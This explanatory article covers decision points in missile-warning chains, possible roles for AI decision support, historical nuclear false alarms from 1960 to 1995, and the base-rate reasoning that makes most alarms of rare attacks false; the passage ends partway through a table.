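# Human decision points in AI-supported military command: how AI can catch and create false alarms

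## What happens between a sensor reading and a commander's decision?

Military commanders usually learn of an attack through a warning system. Sensors pick up a signal, computers process it, and staff assess it and report to someone with the authority to respond. Armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to these systems, partly to catch false warnings and partly to cope with more data than analysts can read. The people judging a warning may therefore see evidence that software has already labelled, combined or summarised.

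The warning chain runs from a sensor reading to a commander's decision in six steps: sensing, processing, combining, assessing, reporting and deciding. A decision point is a step where a named person must judge the evidence before the process continues. For American nuclear forces, the chain is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes NC3 as the people, equipment and systems that let the President make informed nuclear decisions and have them carried out. NC3 has more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links.

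| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Heat from a rocket motor; later, radar echoes | A detection | Sensor software with preset thresholds |
| Processing | Detections from one kind of sensor | An event report: what, where, when, which direction | Software, then an operator |
| Combining | Infrared reports, radar tracks, known scheduled launches | One account of the event | Correlation software and warning-centre staff |
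| Assessing | The combined account, plus intelligence | A level of confidence that an attack is under way | The duty team, then a senior commander |
| Reporting | The assessment | A briefing with response options | Senior officers in conference |
| Deciding | The briefing | An order, or no order | The President |

### From a hot plume to a report

Suppose a missile leaves a silo in Russia. Satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System, orbiting high above the equator, detect the intense infrared radiation from its burning motor. They send the data to a ground station at Buckley in Colorado, where software turns them into an event report for the command centres.

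Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026) is the fullest public account of this stage. It is a close reading of a partly censored 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which operates the country's nuclear forces. The instruction, which newer procedures may have replaced, divides early warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch from a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means using the missile's location and direction to work out whether it threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means sending the result to the command centres.

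The instruction also acknowledges that operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never bring it to zero. In effect, they adjust a threshold, the strength of evidence at which a system raises an alarm. A high threshold produces fewer false alarms (warnings of an attack or threat that does not exist) but more misses (real attacks that the system does not report or that someone dismisses after it reports them). The instruction names two of these errors at regional warning units. A "false report" is a released report of an event that did not occur, and a "mission failure" is a genuine missile event that an operator did not release.

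The right balance between speed and accuracy depends on what the warning is for. Troops near a front line may have very little time to take cover from a short-range missile, so regional commanders have adopted what STRATCOM calls "assured" warning: they take the fastest report available and accept that more reports will be false. Strategic warning, which could lead to a nuclear order, has to be "unambiguous". Hayes doubts that such clear information is often available, and he thinks it is misleading to design procedures as though it were.

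### Why the United States uses two kinds of sensor

An infrared satellite detects a missile by its heat, so it can follow the missile only while the motor burns. It can also detect other hot or bright sources, such as a jet's afterburner. A radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo from a solid object, so it can track the missile after the motor stops burning. American early-warning radars are in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom. They confirm that something is in flight, and computers use their tracks to predict where it will land.

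Dual phenomenology means confirming a launch with two physically different kinds of sensor. This provides independent corroboration, because the second sensor would not share the first one's error. For example, glare can cause a false infrared detection, but it returns no radar echo. A second infrared satellite helps locate the missile in three dimensions by viewing its plume from another angle, but it is a weaker check because it also measures heat.

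The protection provided by two independent types of sensor has gaps. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction rates a type of sensor "green", the best rating, when it covers at least 75 per cent of the area from which a threat might come, so up to a quarter of that area can lack one of the two checks. The checks also stop being independent when one computer receives both data streams, because a fault in that computer can corrupt both.

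Public accounts disagree about how far a warning travels before the radars confirm it. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat, a requirement known as dual phenomenology. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, gives a timeline in which the President hears of the threat on satellite evidence alone, and the radars confirm it while he is already considering his options. An Air Force officer's account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Defensive Watch* (1985), may explain the difference. He wrote that no significant action normally followed until a second source had verified the sighting, but he made an exception for early and substantial evidence from a single source.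 If Blair was right, the President can be alerted before dual phenomenology is satisfied, so it is a check only on his decision.

### Assessment and the conference

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly, assesses missile attacks on North America. STRATCOM takes over if the responsible command cannot do the job, and Congressional Research Service (2026) lists missile threat assessment among STRATCOM's missions. In 1985 the NORAD officer on duty spoke directly to the sensor sites, and operators at one type of radar sent their data along with their own confidence in the report. In Blair's timeline, the early-warning teams at both commands must state an initial confidence that North America faces a nuclear missile threat: none, medium or high. This is the first point in the chain where people must say whether they believe the warning.

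After sensors detect a launch, staff must judge whether it is part of an attack, which is harder than confirming that a missile has flown. Real launches are routine. Hayes cites a figure of between six and 20 detected by the Buckley station in an uneventful shift. Almost all are tests, space launches or missiles fired in other countries' wars. Infrared detectors can't supply the knowledge needed to tell these from an attack. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a Canadian general described NORAD staff working with intelligence partners every day to study the geopolitical situation around launches.

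On the evening of 14 March 1980, American sensors detected missile launches from the Kurile Islands, north of Japan. Launches there were not unusual, but the "fan" of one missile's track, the spread of places it might be heading for, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom told the President's national security adviser the next day (*Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, 1980). NORAD and the Pentagon's National Military Command Center convened senior officers in a Threat Assessment Conference, and later ended it. The missile was real and the satellites had not malfunctioned, but there was no threat. A machine that correctly labelled the object as a missile would not have settled whether it was a threat.

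Missile warning conferences had three levels. A Missile Display Conference was routine and linked the command posts whenever a launch needed evaluating. A Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior people. The highest level was the Missile Attack Conference, which NORAD's commander would start. According to the National Security Archive, a research centre that publishes declassified documents, the most senior participant would then decide whether the situation required the President. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction uses the newer names National Event Conference and National Threat Conference.

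Some people who pass a warning up the chain of command do not assess it. A 1977 White House procedure sheet, held at the National Security Archive, told communications staff who received an emergency conference call to notify the national security adviser or the deputy. If anyone asked the staff for an assessment, the staff were to decline and offer that person a place in the conference.

In Blair's account, after a medium or high confidence report, staff pass the warning to the President and call whichever advisers they can reach. STRATCOM's commander describes the threat, the response options and their expected casualties, and makes a recommendation. The other participants listen unless the President asks for their views, and some may not join in time. Only the President can order nuclear use. Before passing on an order, the Pentagon's command centre asks the President for a code, which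 confirms the President's identity but does not test whether the warning is true. All of this must happen within a missile's flight time of about half an hour.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers and diplomats describe a person's place in an automated process in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the next step cannot happen until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the system proceeds and nobody can approve or stop it.

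One warning chain can contain all of these arrangements. A satellite sends its detections to the command centres without human approval. An operator at a regional warning unit must release each missile report. In peacetime this requires two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, but the site commander may reduce this to one in a crisis. The second action guards against accidental release but doesn't require the operator to look at the evidence again, so a human can be in the loop at a step that is hardly a decision point.

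Policy documents use the words more loosely. Cortino and Murphy explain "human in the loop" as meaning that people hold authority and moral responsibility for the use of lethal force, which concerns the end of the chain. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds that states have no shared definition of these terms or of "human control", although several governments have pledged to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

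### Old automation and new

Warning systems have relied on automation for decades, mostly in the form of fixed rules. If a heat signature or a trajectory passes a preset threshold, the system raises an alert and classifies it. Other rules handle routine tasks. For example, the American network sends each message over a fast link and again over a slower one built to survive an attack, and a program deletes the duplicate. An engineer can read a fixed rule and see why it fired, but the rule can fail in cases its author did not foresee. Fixed rules did not prevent the alarm of 1983, when the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system falsely reported an American missile attack.

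AI decision support is software that uses machine learning or a language model to detect, combine, interpret or recommend, while a person decides. Developers train the software on examples rather than writing its rules by hand, and even they may be unable to explain a particular result. Three kinds matter for warning, and they are used at different steps between the sensor reading and the commander's decision.

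- **Classifiers** label a signal, and so work at sensing and processing. In 2024, according to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing one for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile.
- **Fusion software** links signals. Sensor fusion, the combining of readings from several sensors into one picture or track, is older than machine learning, but a learned system can propose connections that no engineer specified. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would join satellite, radar and intelligence data and point out links that analysts might miss.
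- **Language models** produce text. They can summarise reports for a conference or recommend a course of action, which places them at assessing and reporting. Su and colleagues note that history offers very few nuclear crises from which a machine could learn, and that many experts doubt whether language models can give sound advice in a fast, high-stakes one.

If a classifier mislabels an object, someone with the radar track in front of them may notice, but a mistake in a language model's summary reaches senior officers as a finished sentence, several steps away from the sensor readings behind it.

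Air defence follows the same steps. A radar detects an aircraft, operators try to identify it, and a commander decides whether to send fighters or fire. Intelligence-led operations start from intercepted messages and imagery instead of a missile plume, but analysts still combine and assess the material and report to whoever makes the decision. In the 2026 war with Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets.

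### The claim, and how much of it outsiders can check

Agahi argues, as many writers on the subject do, that AI should support human judgement and not replace it. AI could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or recognise that a warning comes from a faulty sensor. The same software could also give a wrong assessment or lack political and military context, and officials under pressure might rely on it too much. On this view, a person should judge the evidence at chosen steps in the warning chain. Whether that follows depends on how often the software errs in each direction and whether the people at those steps would notice.

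The public record on AI in American nuclear warning consists mostly of stated intentions. STRATCOM's annual statement to Congress first included a section on AI in NC3 in 2025. Saltini and colleagues report that General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, called AI "central" to modernising the system and named data processing and decision support among its uses, with human judgement as the final authority on nuclear use. Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed AI integration among the Pentagon's current modernisation efforts in a speech reported in Salem's *STRATCOM*.

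Outside observers read these signs differently. Saltini and colleagues think the newest AI is very likely already being integrated, and they point to OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with the American nuclear weapons laboratories. That work involves testing models on research tasks and security risks, which is quite different from using one in a warning centre. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* uses contract records and commanders' remarks to argue that AI is entering systems that try to predict launches. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judge that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though some nuclear work continues, including on the cybersecurity of NC3.

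According to Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, the military openly acknowledges regular tests of NC3 but keeps the quantitative results classified, and it is still unclear how it assesses the reliability of AI. In the missile-warning instruction that Hayes obtained, STRATCOM blacked out the ten measures it uses to grade its regional warning reports. It also has not published a current count of the events its staff detect and dismiss each day.

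## What caused the false warnings of the past, and what stopped them?

An official count of dismissed events exists for one 18-month period. After a run of false alarms in 1979 and 1980, two American senators investigated the warning system for the Armed Services Committee. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 1,544 routine Missile Display Conferences in 1979, about four a day, and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, nearly 12 a day. Each was held because a sensor had picked something up or because staff had moved or reconfigured a sensor in a way that might produce odd readings. Officers held another 147 of these conferences over detections that might have threatened North America.

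| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile Display Conference, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat Assessment Conference | 2 | 2 |
| Missile Attack Conference | 0 | 0 |

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, lists five Threat Assessment Conferences in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), while the senators list four. The extra conference is for an alarm on 6 June 1980. A White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), supports the senators' count because it describes the alarm as contained below the level of a Threat Assessment Conference.

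Besides these real detections, computers and communications equipment sometimes sent out false information. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that this might happen two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of it before June 1980.

The four Threat Assessment Conferences each had a different cause. One was the Soviet launch from the Kuriles in March 1980, which was real. Another, on 3 October 1979, began when a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Zbigniew Brzezinski, the President's national security adviser, that one of three West Coast radars had indicated a submarine-launched missile "with high confidence". It was due to land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. Technically, the duty officer at the Pentagon should have started a higher-level call to bring in Brzezinski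 and the Defense Secretary. He held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom had been wondering how to use the four or five minutes he had left.

Errors inside NORAD's computers caused the other two conferences, which are among the five alarms that writers on nuclear risk cite most often.

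| Date | Where the error entered | How far the warning went | How long it lasted | What refuted it | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | Processing: a radar system in Greenland took echoes from the Moon for missiles | NORAD headquarters | Brief; no reliable figure | The Moon's position; the Soviet leader was in New York | NORAD officers |
| 9 November 1979 | Combining: a simulated attack reached the live display | NORAD, the bomber command and the Pentagon; aircraft took off | 3 minutes of false data; 8 minutes to an assessment | Satellites and radars showed no launches | NORAD officers |
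| 3 June 1980 | Reporting: a chip put false numbers into outgoing messages | The bomber command and the Pentagon; bomber crews started engines | 2–3 minutes to recognise; false counts went on longer | Sensors showed nothing; the counts made no sense | Duty officers, then NORAD's commander |
| 26 September 1983 | Sensing: Soviet satellites took sunlight on clouds for launches | The satellite warning centre; accounts differ on how much higher | Several minutes | Too few missiles; no radar track | Stanislav Petrov |
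| 25 January 1995 | Combining: notice of a research launch had not reached the radar staff | The Russian President | About 8 minutes in the usual account | The rocket's track led away from Russia | Senior Russian officers |

### The Moon over Norway, 1960

A new radar at Thule in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles to NORAD. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* attributes the report to "moonrise over Norway" and, citing the Union of Concerned Scientists, says NORAD went to its maximum alert level. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on a declassified official history, says staff quickly understood that the report was false.

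A radar measures distance by timing an echo. An echo from a missile 4,000 kilometres away returns in less than three hundredths of a second, but one from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds, and by then the radar has sent out many more pulses. Software that does not allow for such a late echo can match it to a recent pulse and so place the object thousands of kilometres away instead of hundreds of thousands. On this explanation, no equipment had failed; the radar detected a real object, but the processing rules did not account for echoes from that far away.

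In the usual account, Roy Slemon, the Canadian officer who was then NORAD's deputy commander, asked where Nikita Khrushchev was. The Soviet leader was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made an attack on the United States that day very unlikely. The story comes from later retellings, so it is weaker evidence than the documents on the American alarms of 1979 and 1980. If the story is right, the doubt began with information that no sensor could provide.

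### A simulated war on the live screens, 1979

In November 1979, according to the U.S. Space Force, staff at NORAD's base inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado were due to test new warning software by simulating a third world war on an off-line backup system. The simulation appeared on the live warning display, as well as at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran U.S. bombers and land-based missiles.

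Four months after the alarm, NORAD's commander still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. He also acknowledged that engineers could not replicate the precise failure. Many accounts, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, blame a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion. The Archive's documents describe test software whose output "inexplicably" crossed into the live system.

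The false attack was hard to recognise because its designers had meant it to look real. According to an official report in the National Security Archive's collection, the operations staff could not immediately identify the display as spurious and were right to begin alerting forces and checking the evidence. Yet NORAD briefers told Senator Hart that December that officers had thought the warning was very probably false almost from the outset. Both statements can be true if the display looked convincing but the sensors did not support it. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes how officers checked the raw satellite data and the early-warning radars, none of which showed an attack.

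The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data lasted three minutes and that NORAD assessed after eight minutes that no attack was under way. According to a National Security Archive headline, which mentions 1,400 missiles on the screens, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way. The headline is very probably a mistake, because under the White House's notification rules, also in the Archive's collection, a medium or high assessment from NORAD would have immediately turned the call into a Missile Attack Conference, and Hart and Goldwater found that nobody had ever convened one.

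While the officers were checking, ten fighters took off from three bases in the United States and Canada. The plane from which the President would command a nuclear war also took off, without the President on board.

Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, told the most famous story about the November alarm, but he or Brzezinski may have combined it with the alarm of June 1980. Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. In Gates's telling, Brzezinski was one minute from calling the President when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. However, PBS puts the start of the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m. The June alarm did begin in the middle of the night, and it produced false counts full of 2s and 0s, which would fit the figure of 2,200 but not 250.

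NORAD had asked for a separate computer for running tests but was refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force installed one for $16 million.

### A chip that wrote 2s, 1980

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980 a chip failed in the device that formatted the messages. The device then randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s and sent different numbers to different command posts.

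At about 2.26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent the alert crews to their bombers and told them to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles too.

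SAC could check part of the warning against a second source. The satellites and coastal radars sent their data directly to all four main command posts, as well as to NORAD for analysis, and these direct feeds showed no attack. Hart and Goldwater report that officers also disbelieved the warning because the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce and differed between command posts. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that the right people had recognised the error within two to three minutes. NORAD's own staff were less able to check the warning because they had no display of what their computers were sending out.

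An attempt to end the alarm caused a further alert. The Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference largely to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the checklist for that type of conference required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare to take off. It did so after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

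Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and reproduced it. SAC's crews started their engines again.

Press reports emphasized the chip's price, 46 cents. GAO put more weight on the lack of software checks on outgoing messages, which allowed one faulty part to generate false signs of a Soviet attack. GAO's explanation is more useful because any system with enough parts will have some that fail. It also holds up better if the engineers blamed the wrong part. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests.

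The repairs changed both equipment and orders. NORAD replaced the imitation warnings with plain test messages, added a display of its outgoing traffic, and wrote software to compare what went into a message with what came out. Until then, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on *any* indication of attack. Brown explained that because SAC no longer kept armed bombers in the air, crews on the ground had to react to every warning, however unlikely, or risk destruction on the runway. A NORAD paper in the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications* describes a new procedure, under which SAC would wait for medium or high confidence from NORAD, or for data directly from the sensors, before alerting the bombers. This added a decision point between the warning and the alert, but would cause some delay if the attack was real.

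The command posts had dealt well with the bad data, but Hart and Goldwater also noted "an air of confusion" that followed while staff searched for its source. The senators asked whether the same staff could have handled a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

### Five missiles from America, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow, reported an incoming American missile, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was an engineer responsible for monitoring the output of the Oko satellites and notifying his superiors of an attack. He judged the warning to be false. Investigators later traced it to a rare alignment of sunlight on high clouds with the satellites' orbits.

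The error came at a bad time. Soviet air defences had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Soviet leaders also feared a surprise attack so much that their agents abroad were looking for signs of one under a programme called RYaN.

Petrov gave several reasons for his judgement, some better than others. He had learned in training that an American first strike would be massive, since a small one would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, recalls Petrov's remark that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. This was sound reasoning about what an attacker would want, but it depended on the false warning showing only a few missiles. If Petrov had been in Colorado in November 1979, with some 1,400 missiles on the screen, the same reasoning would have supported believing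 the warning.

He also distrusted the satellites, which were new and had a doubtful record. Distrust of a detector is a reason to look for other evidence, but it can't separate false warnings from true ones by itself, because an officer who discounts every warning will also discount a real attack.

The Soviet ground radars had picked up nothing. The same kind of check ended the American alarms, but it was weak evidence in the first minutes because ground radars cannot see a missile until it rises above the horizon. For the American system, the National Security Archive gives about 15 minutes of warning from radar and 25 to 30 from satellites. If the Soviet figures were similar, Petrov would have had to wait ten minutes or so before an empty radar screen was useful evidence. When he dismissed the first missile, he was relying mainly on his view of American strategy and his low opinion of the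 equipment.

In the popular account, Soviet doctrine required an immediate counter-attack after a warning, so Petrov saved the world by refusing to pass the warning on. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, called the incident the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. Oleg Kalugin, a former head of KGB foreign counter-intelligence, thought a confirmed warning might have persuaded the Soviet leadership to strike first.

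Some historians see Petrov as an early step in a longer chain of checks. His report would have gone to senior officers and then to political leaders, who could have waited for the radars to confirm it. Russia's mission to the United Nations made a similar argument in 2006, when Petrov received an award in New York. It stated that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could have decided to use nuclear weapons based on a single system, without confirmation from others. The mission had an obvious interest in making the Soviet system look safe, but the argument doesn't depend on its word, because no missiles were coming and the radars would have detected none however Petrov had reported the warning.

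Nobody can know whether the leadership would have waited, and accounts differ on whether Petrov told his superiors about the warning at the time or held it back. The evidence supports a smaller claim than the popular one: Petrov kept a false report of an attack from going up the chain of command with an officer's endorsement, at a time when leaders were inclined to believe it.

His superiors praised him at first, but he received no reward and later recalled being reprimanded for failing to fill in the duty log. He believed that rewarding him would have meant punishing the influential scientists who had built the system. Soviet engineers corrected the fault by comparing the satellites' readings with those of another satellite in a different orbit. Even a second infrared satellite is a good check against glare, because sunlight that dazzles one is unlikely to dazzle another at a different angle.

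### A research rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, a rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights took off from Norway. Kimball writes that on Russian radars it looked like the start of an American nuclear attack. It resembled a Trident, the missile carried by American submarines, and a single Trident exploding high above Russia could have blinded the radars before a larger strike. Petrov had been reassured by the small number of missiles in his warning, but that reasoning did not apply here.

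Norway had announced the launch in advance, but by the usual account the notice never reached the radar crews. The sensors worked, and the operators were right that a large rocket was climbing, so better sensors would not have prevented the alarm. The same was true of the Kurile launches of 1980.

This warning reached a higher level of command than any of the other four. President Boris Yeltsin activated the portable system through which he could authorise nuclear use, though the best-known evidence for this is his own statement to reporters the next day. In the account most writers repeat, senior officers could see from the rocket's track after about eight minutes that it was heading out to sea. Good relations with the United States at the time gave them another reason to wait.

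### How close did these alarms come to war?

Official judgements of the American cases conflict. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. Trained people had evaluated the data at every step, and starting a bomber's engines is very different from sending it to attack. Brown assured Carter that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. A column in Warrior Maven relies on the senators' report to call claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated, and notes that nobody had ever convened a Missile Attack Conference.

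GAO, by contrast, reported in 1981 that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified four years later that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Kimball counts November 1979 among the most dangerous false alarms of the nuclear age.

Some of this disagreement is about what "close" means. The senators were asking whether anyone nearly ordered a nuclear strike. Their answer is convincing for June 1980, because the officers stopped believing the warning within minutes and the President was not part of the conference. GAO was considering the movement of forces and the effect on the Soviet Union, where there was real alarm. Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the November error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert, raise their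 own alert, and set off a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official would not rule it out.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these alarms in detail, makes a different objection. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that the human checks worked in favourable conditions. If a Soviet missile test had coincided with the false data, or if the two countries had been in a crisis, officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. Sagan also argues that blaming a cheap chip or a careless operator let officials avoid asking whether they had designed the system badly. The test computer is an example, since NORAD had identified the danger and asked for the remedy before the alarm.

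Blair criticized the war plans. In the late 1970s the United States adopted an option to launch its missiles while an attack was still in progress, and he thought this weakened an older safeguard of waiting for proof of the attack. An officer with 20 minutes can wait and dismiss the warning if the radar shows nothing, but an officer with five minutes may have to act before the radars could have detected anything.

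Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, worried less about any one alarm than about the "complacency" with which officials handled them. Later events partly support his concern. In March 1980, NORAD's commander promised "stringent safeguards" against a repetition, but the chip failed less than three months later. In 1985, GAO found that false events were still occurring, even though NORAD had dealt with the problems that caused the earlier ones.

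### Why five stopped alarms give no probability

These five cases give little assurance that the warning chain is reliable, even though none ended in a nuclear launch. If each serious alarm had a probability *p* of ending in a launch, and the alarms were independent of one another, the chance of stopping all five would be (1 − *p*)⁵. That chance is 59 per cent if *p* is 10 per cent, and still about one in 20 if *p* is 45 per cent. Five successes are therefore compatible with a wide range of risks, from tiny to intolerable.

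Adding the thousands of routine conferences would not help much, because staff dismissed nearly all of them before anyone considered a response. These conferences show that operators are good at rejecting ordinary false alarms, but rejecting one that looks like an attack is a different skill.

The sample is also skewed, because it includes only alarms that someone stopped. If one had led to a full nuclear war, there might be nobody left to record it. Air defence crews work with shorter deadlines and less destructive weapons, and their failures do enter the record. In 1988, for example, an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

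The list is also incomplete. False warnings occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and stayed almost unknown for many years. The public first learned of Petrov's alarm in the 1990s. A minor version of the chip fault occurred on 28 May 1980 but became public only in 2012, when the National Security Archive published the documents. Governments have had reasons to keep quiet about such events, and an alarm that embarrassed nobody was unlikely to become public.

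## Why are most alarms of a rare attack false, even from a good detector?

If real attacks are rare enough, almost every alarm will be false, even from an excellent detector. None of the 147 conferences that American officers held in 1979 and early 1980 over possible threats to North America turned out to concern an attack, but such a record need not mean the sensors were poor. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how alarms like these could lead to war. In a supplement to that paper, Barrett and colleagues put the number of Missile Display Conferences at between 43 and 255 a year from 1977 to 1983, a range that must leave out the routine ones.

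### Overlapping signals and the threshold

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s for electronic signals, starts from the fact that evidence is usually ambiguous. A detector might measure the brightness of an infrared flash. Missile launches tend to give high readings and harmless events low ones, but sunlight on a cloud can be very bright and a launch under thick cloud can be dim. On a graph of how often each reading occurs, launches and harmless events form two overlapping humps, and a reading in the overlap could have come from either.

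*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with eye pressure, which doctors measure to look for glaucoma. In its example, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so no reading between 10 and 40 is conclusive. CREATE (2022), a security research centre at the University of Southern California, argues that the scores of dangerous and harmless air passengers will also overlap, however accurate the screening algorithm is, and that someone has to choose a cut-off.

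That cut-off is the threshold, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Swets and colleagues give illustrative figures for breast cancer screening. If doctors investigate every woman whose estimated chance of cancer is above 5 per cent, they find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2 per cent, they find 95 of every 100 cancers but wrongly alarm 50 of every 100 healthy women.

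Only better information reduces both errors. In one experiment that Swets and colleagues describe, six general radiologists read 118 mammograms unaided. Months later they read them again with two aids, a checklist of features to rate in each image and a computer's estimate of the chance of cancer. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the harmless cases, they found 67 per cent of the cancers unaided and 80 per cent with the aids. With a stricter threshold, they could have used the aids to cut false alarms from 20 per cent to 8 while still finding 67 per cent of the cancers. The aids moved the two humps further apart, which changing the threshold cannot do.

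### From the alarm to the probability of an attack

A detector's error rates describe how it behaves when there is an attack and when there is not. A commander needs to know something else: how probable an attack is now that the alarm has sounded. Bayes' rule connects the two. Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, apply it to attack warning in a form that uses odds, meaning the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack:

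**odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio**

The odds of an attack before the alarm come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the alarm counts as evidence of an attack. It is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, divided by the chance of an alarm if there is not.

A hypothetical satellite examines infrared flashes, one in a million of which comes from an attack. It raises an alarm for 99 per cent of attacks and for one in a thousand harmless flashes. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the likelihood ratio, 0.99 ÷ 0.001 = 990, raising them from about one to a million to about 990 to a million. About 0.1 per cent of alarms are therefore true.

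Counting gives the same answer. Out of a million flashes, one is an attack, which the satellite will almost certainly catch. The other 999,999 are harmless but will set off about a thousand false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

Most of the alarms from a 99 per cent accurate detector can be false if what it detects is rare. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a medical test that is 99 per cent accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. Many people would expect that chance to be 99 per cent, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

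Axelsson studied software that detects break-ins to computers, but his main finding applies to any search for rare events. The false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness far more than the detection rate does. If the invented satellite caught every attack instead of 99 per cent of them, still only 0.1 per cent of its alarms would be true. Reducing its false alarms to one in 10,000 harmless flashes would raise that share to 1 per cent. Axelsson imagined a small network that produced a million log entries a day, 20 of them left by intruders. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even software that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only about one harmless entry in 100,000. He doubted that anyone could build software that accurate.

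Collecting more data can make the problem worse. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses searches in which the number of targets stays roughly fixed while the population grows. Once expected false alarms far outnumber expected true alarms, the chance that any one alarm is true falls towards zero, even if the system rarely errs about any individual. If the satellite's operators extended its coverage to ten million flashes and the extra nine million included no attack, the satellite would produce about 10,000 false alarms and still only one true alarm.

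The table shows how changes to the invented example affect the result. In the rows with two sensors, staff count a warning only if both sensors raise an alarm.

| Arrangement | Base rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the warning is true | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in a million | 990 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 1 in a million | 980,100 | 50% | 2% |
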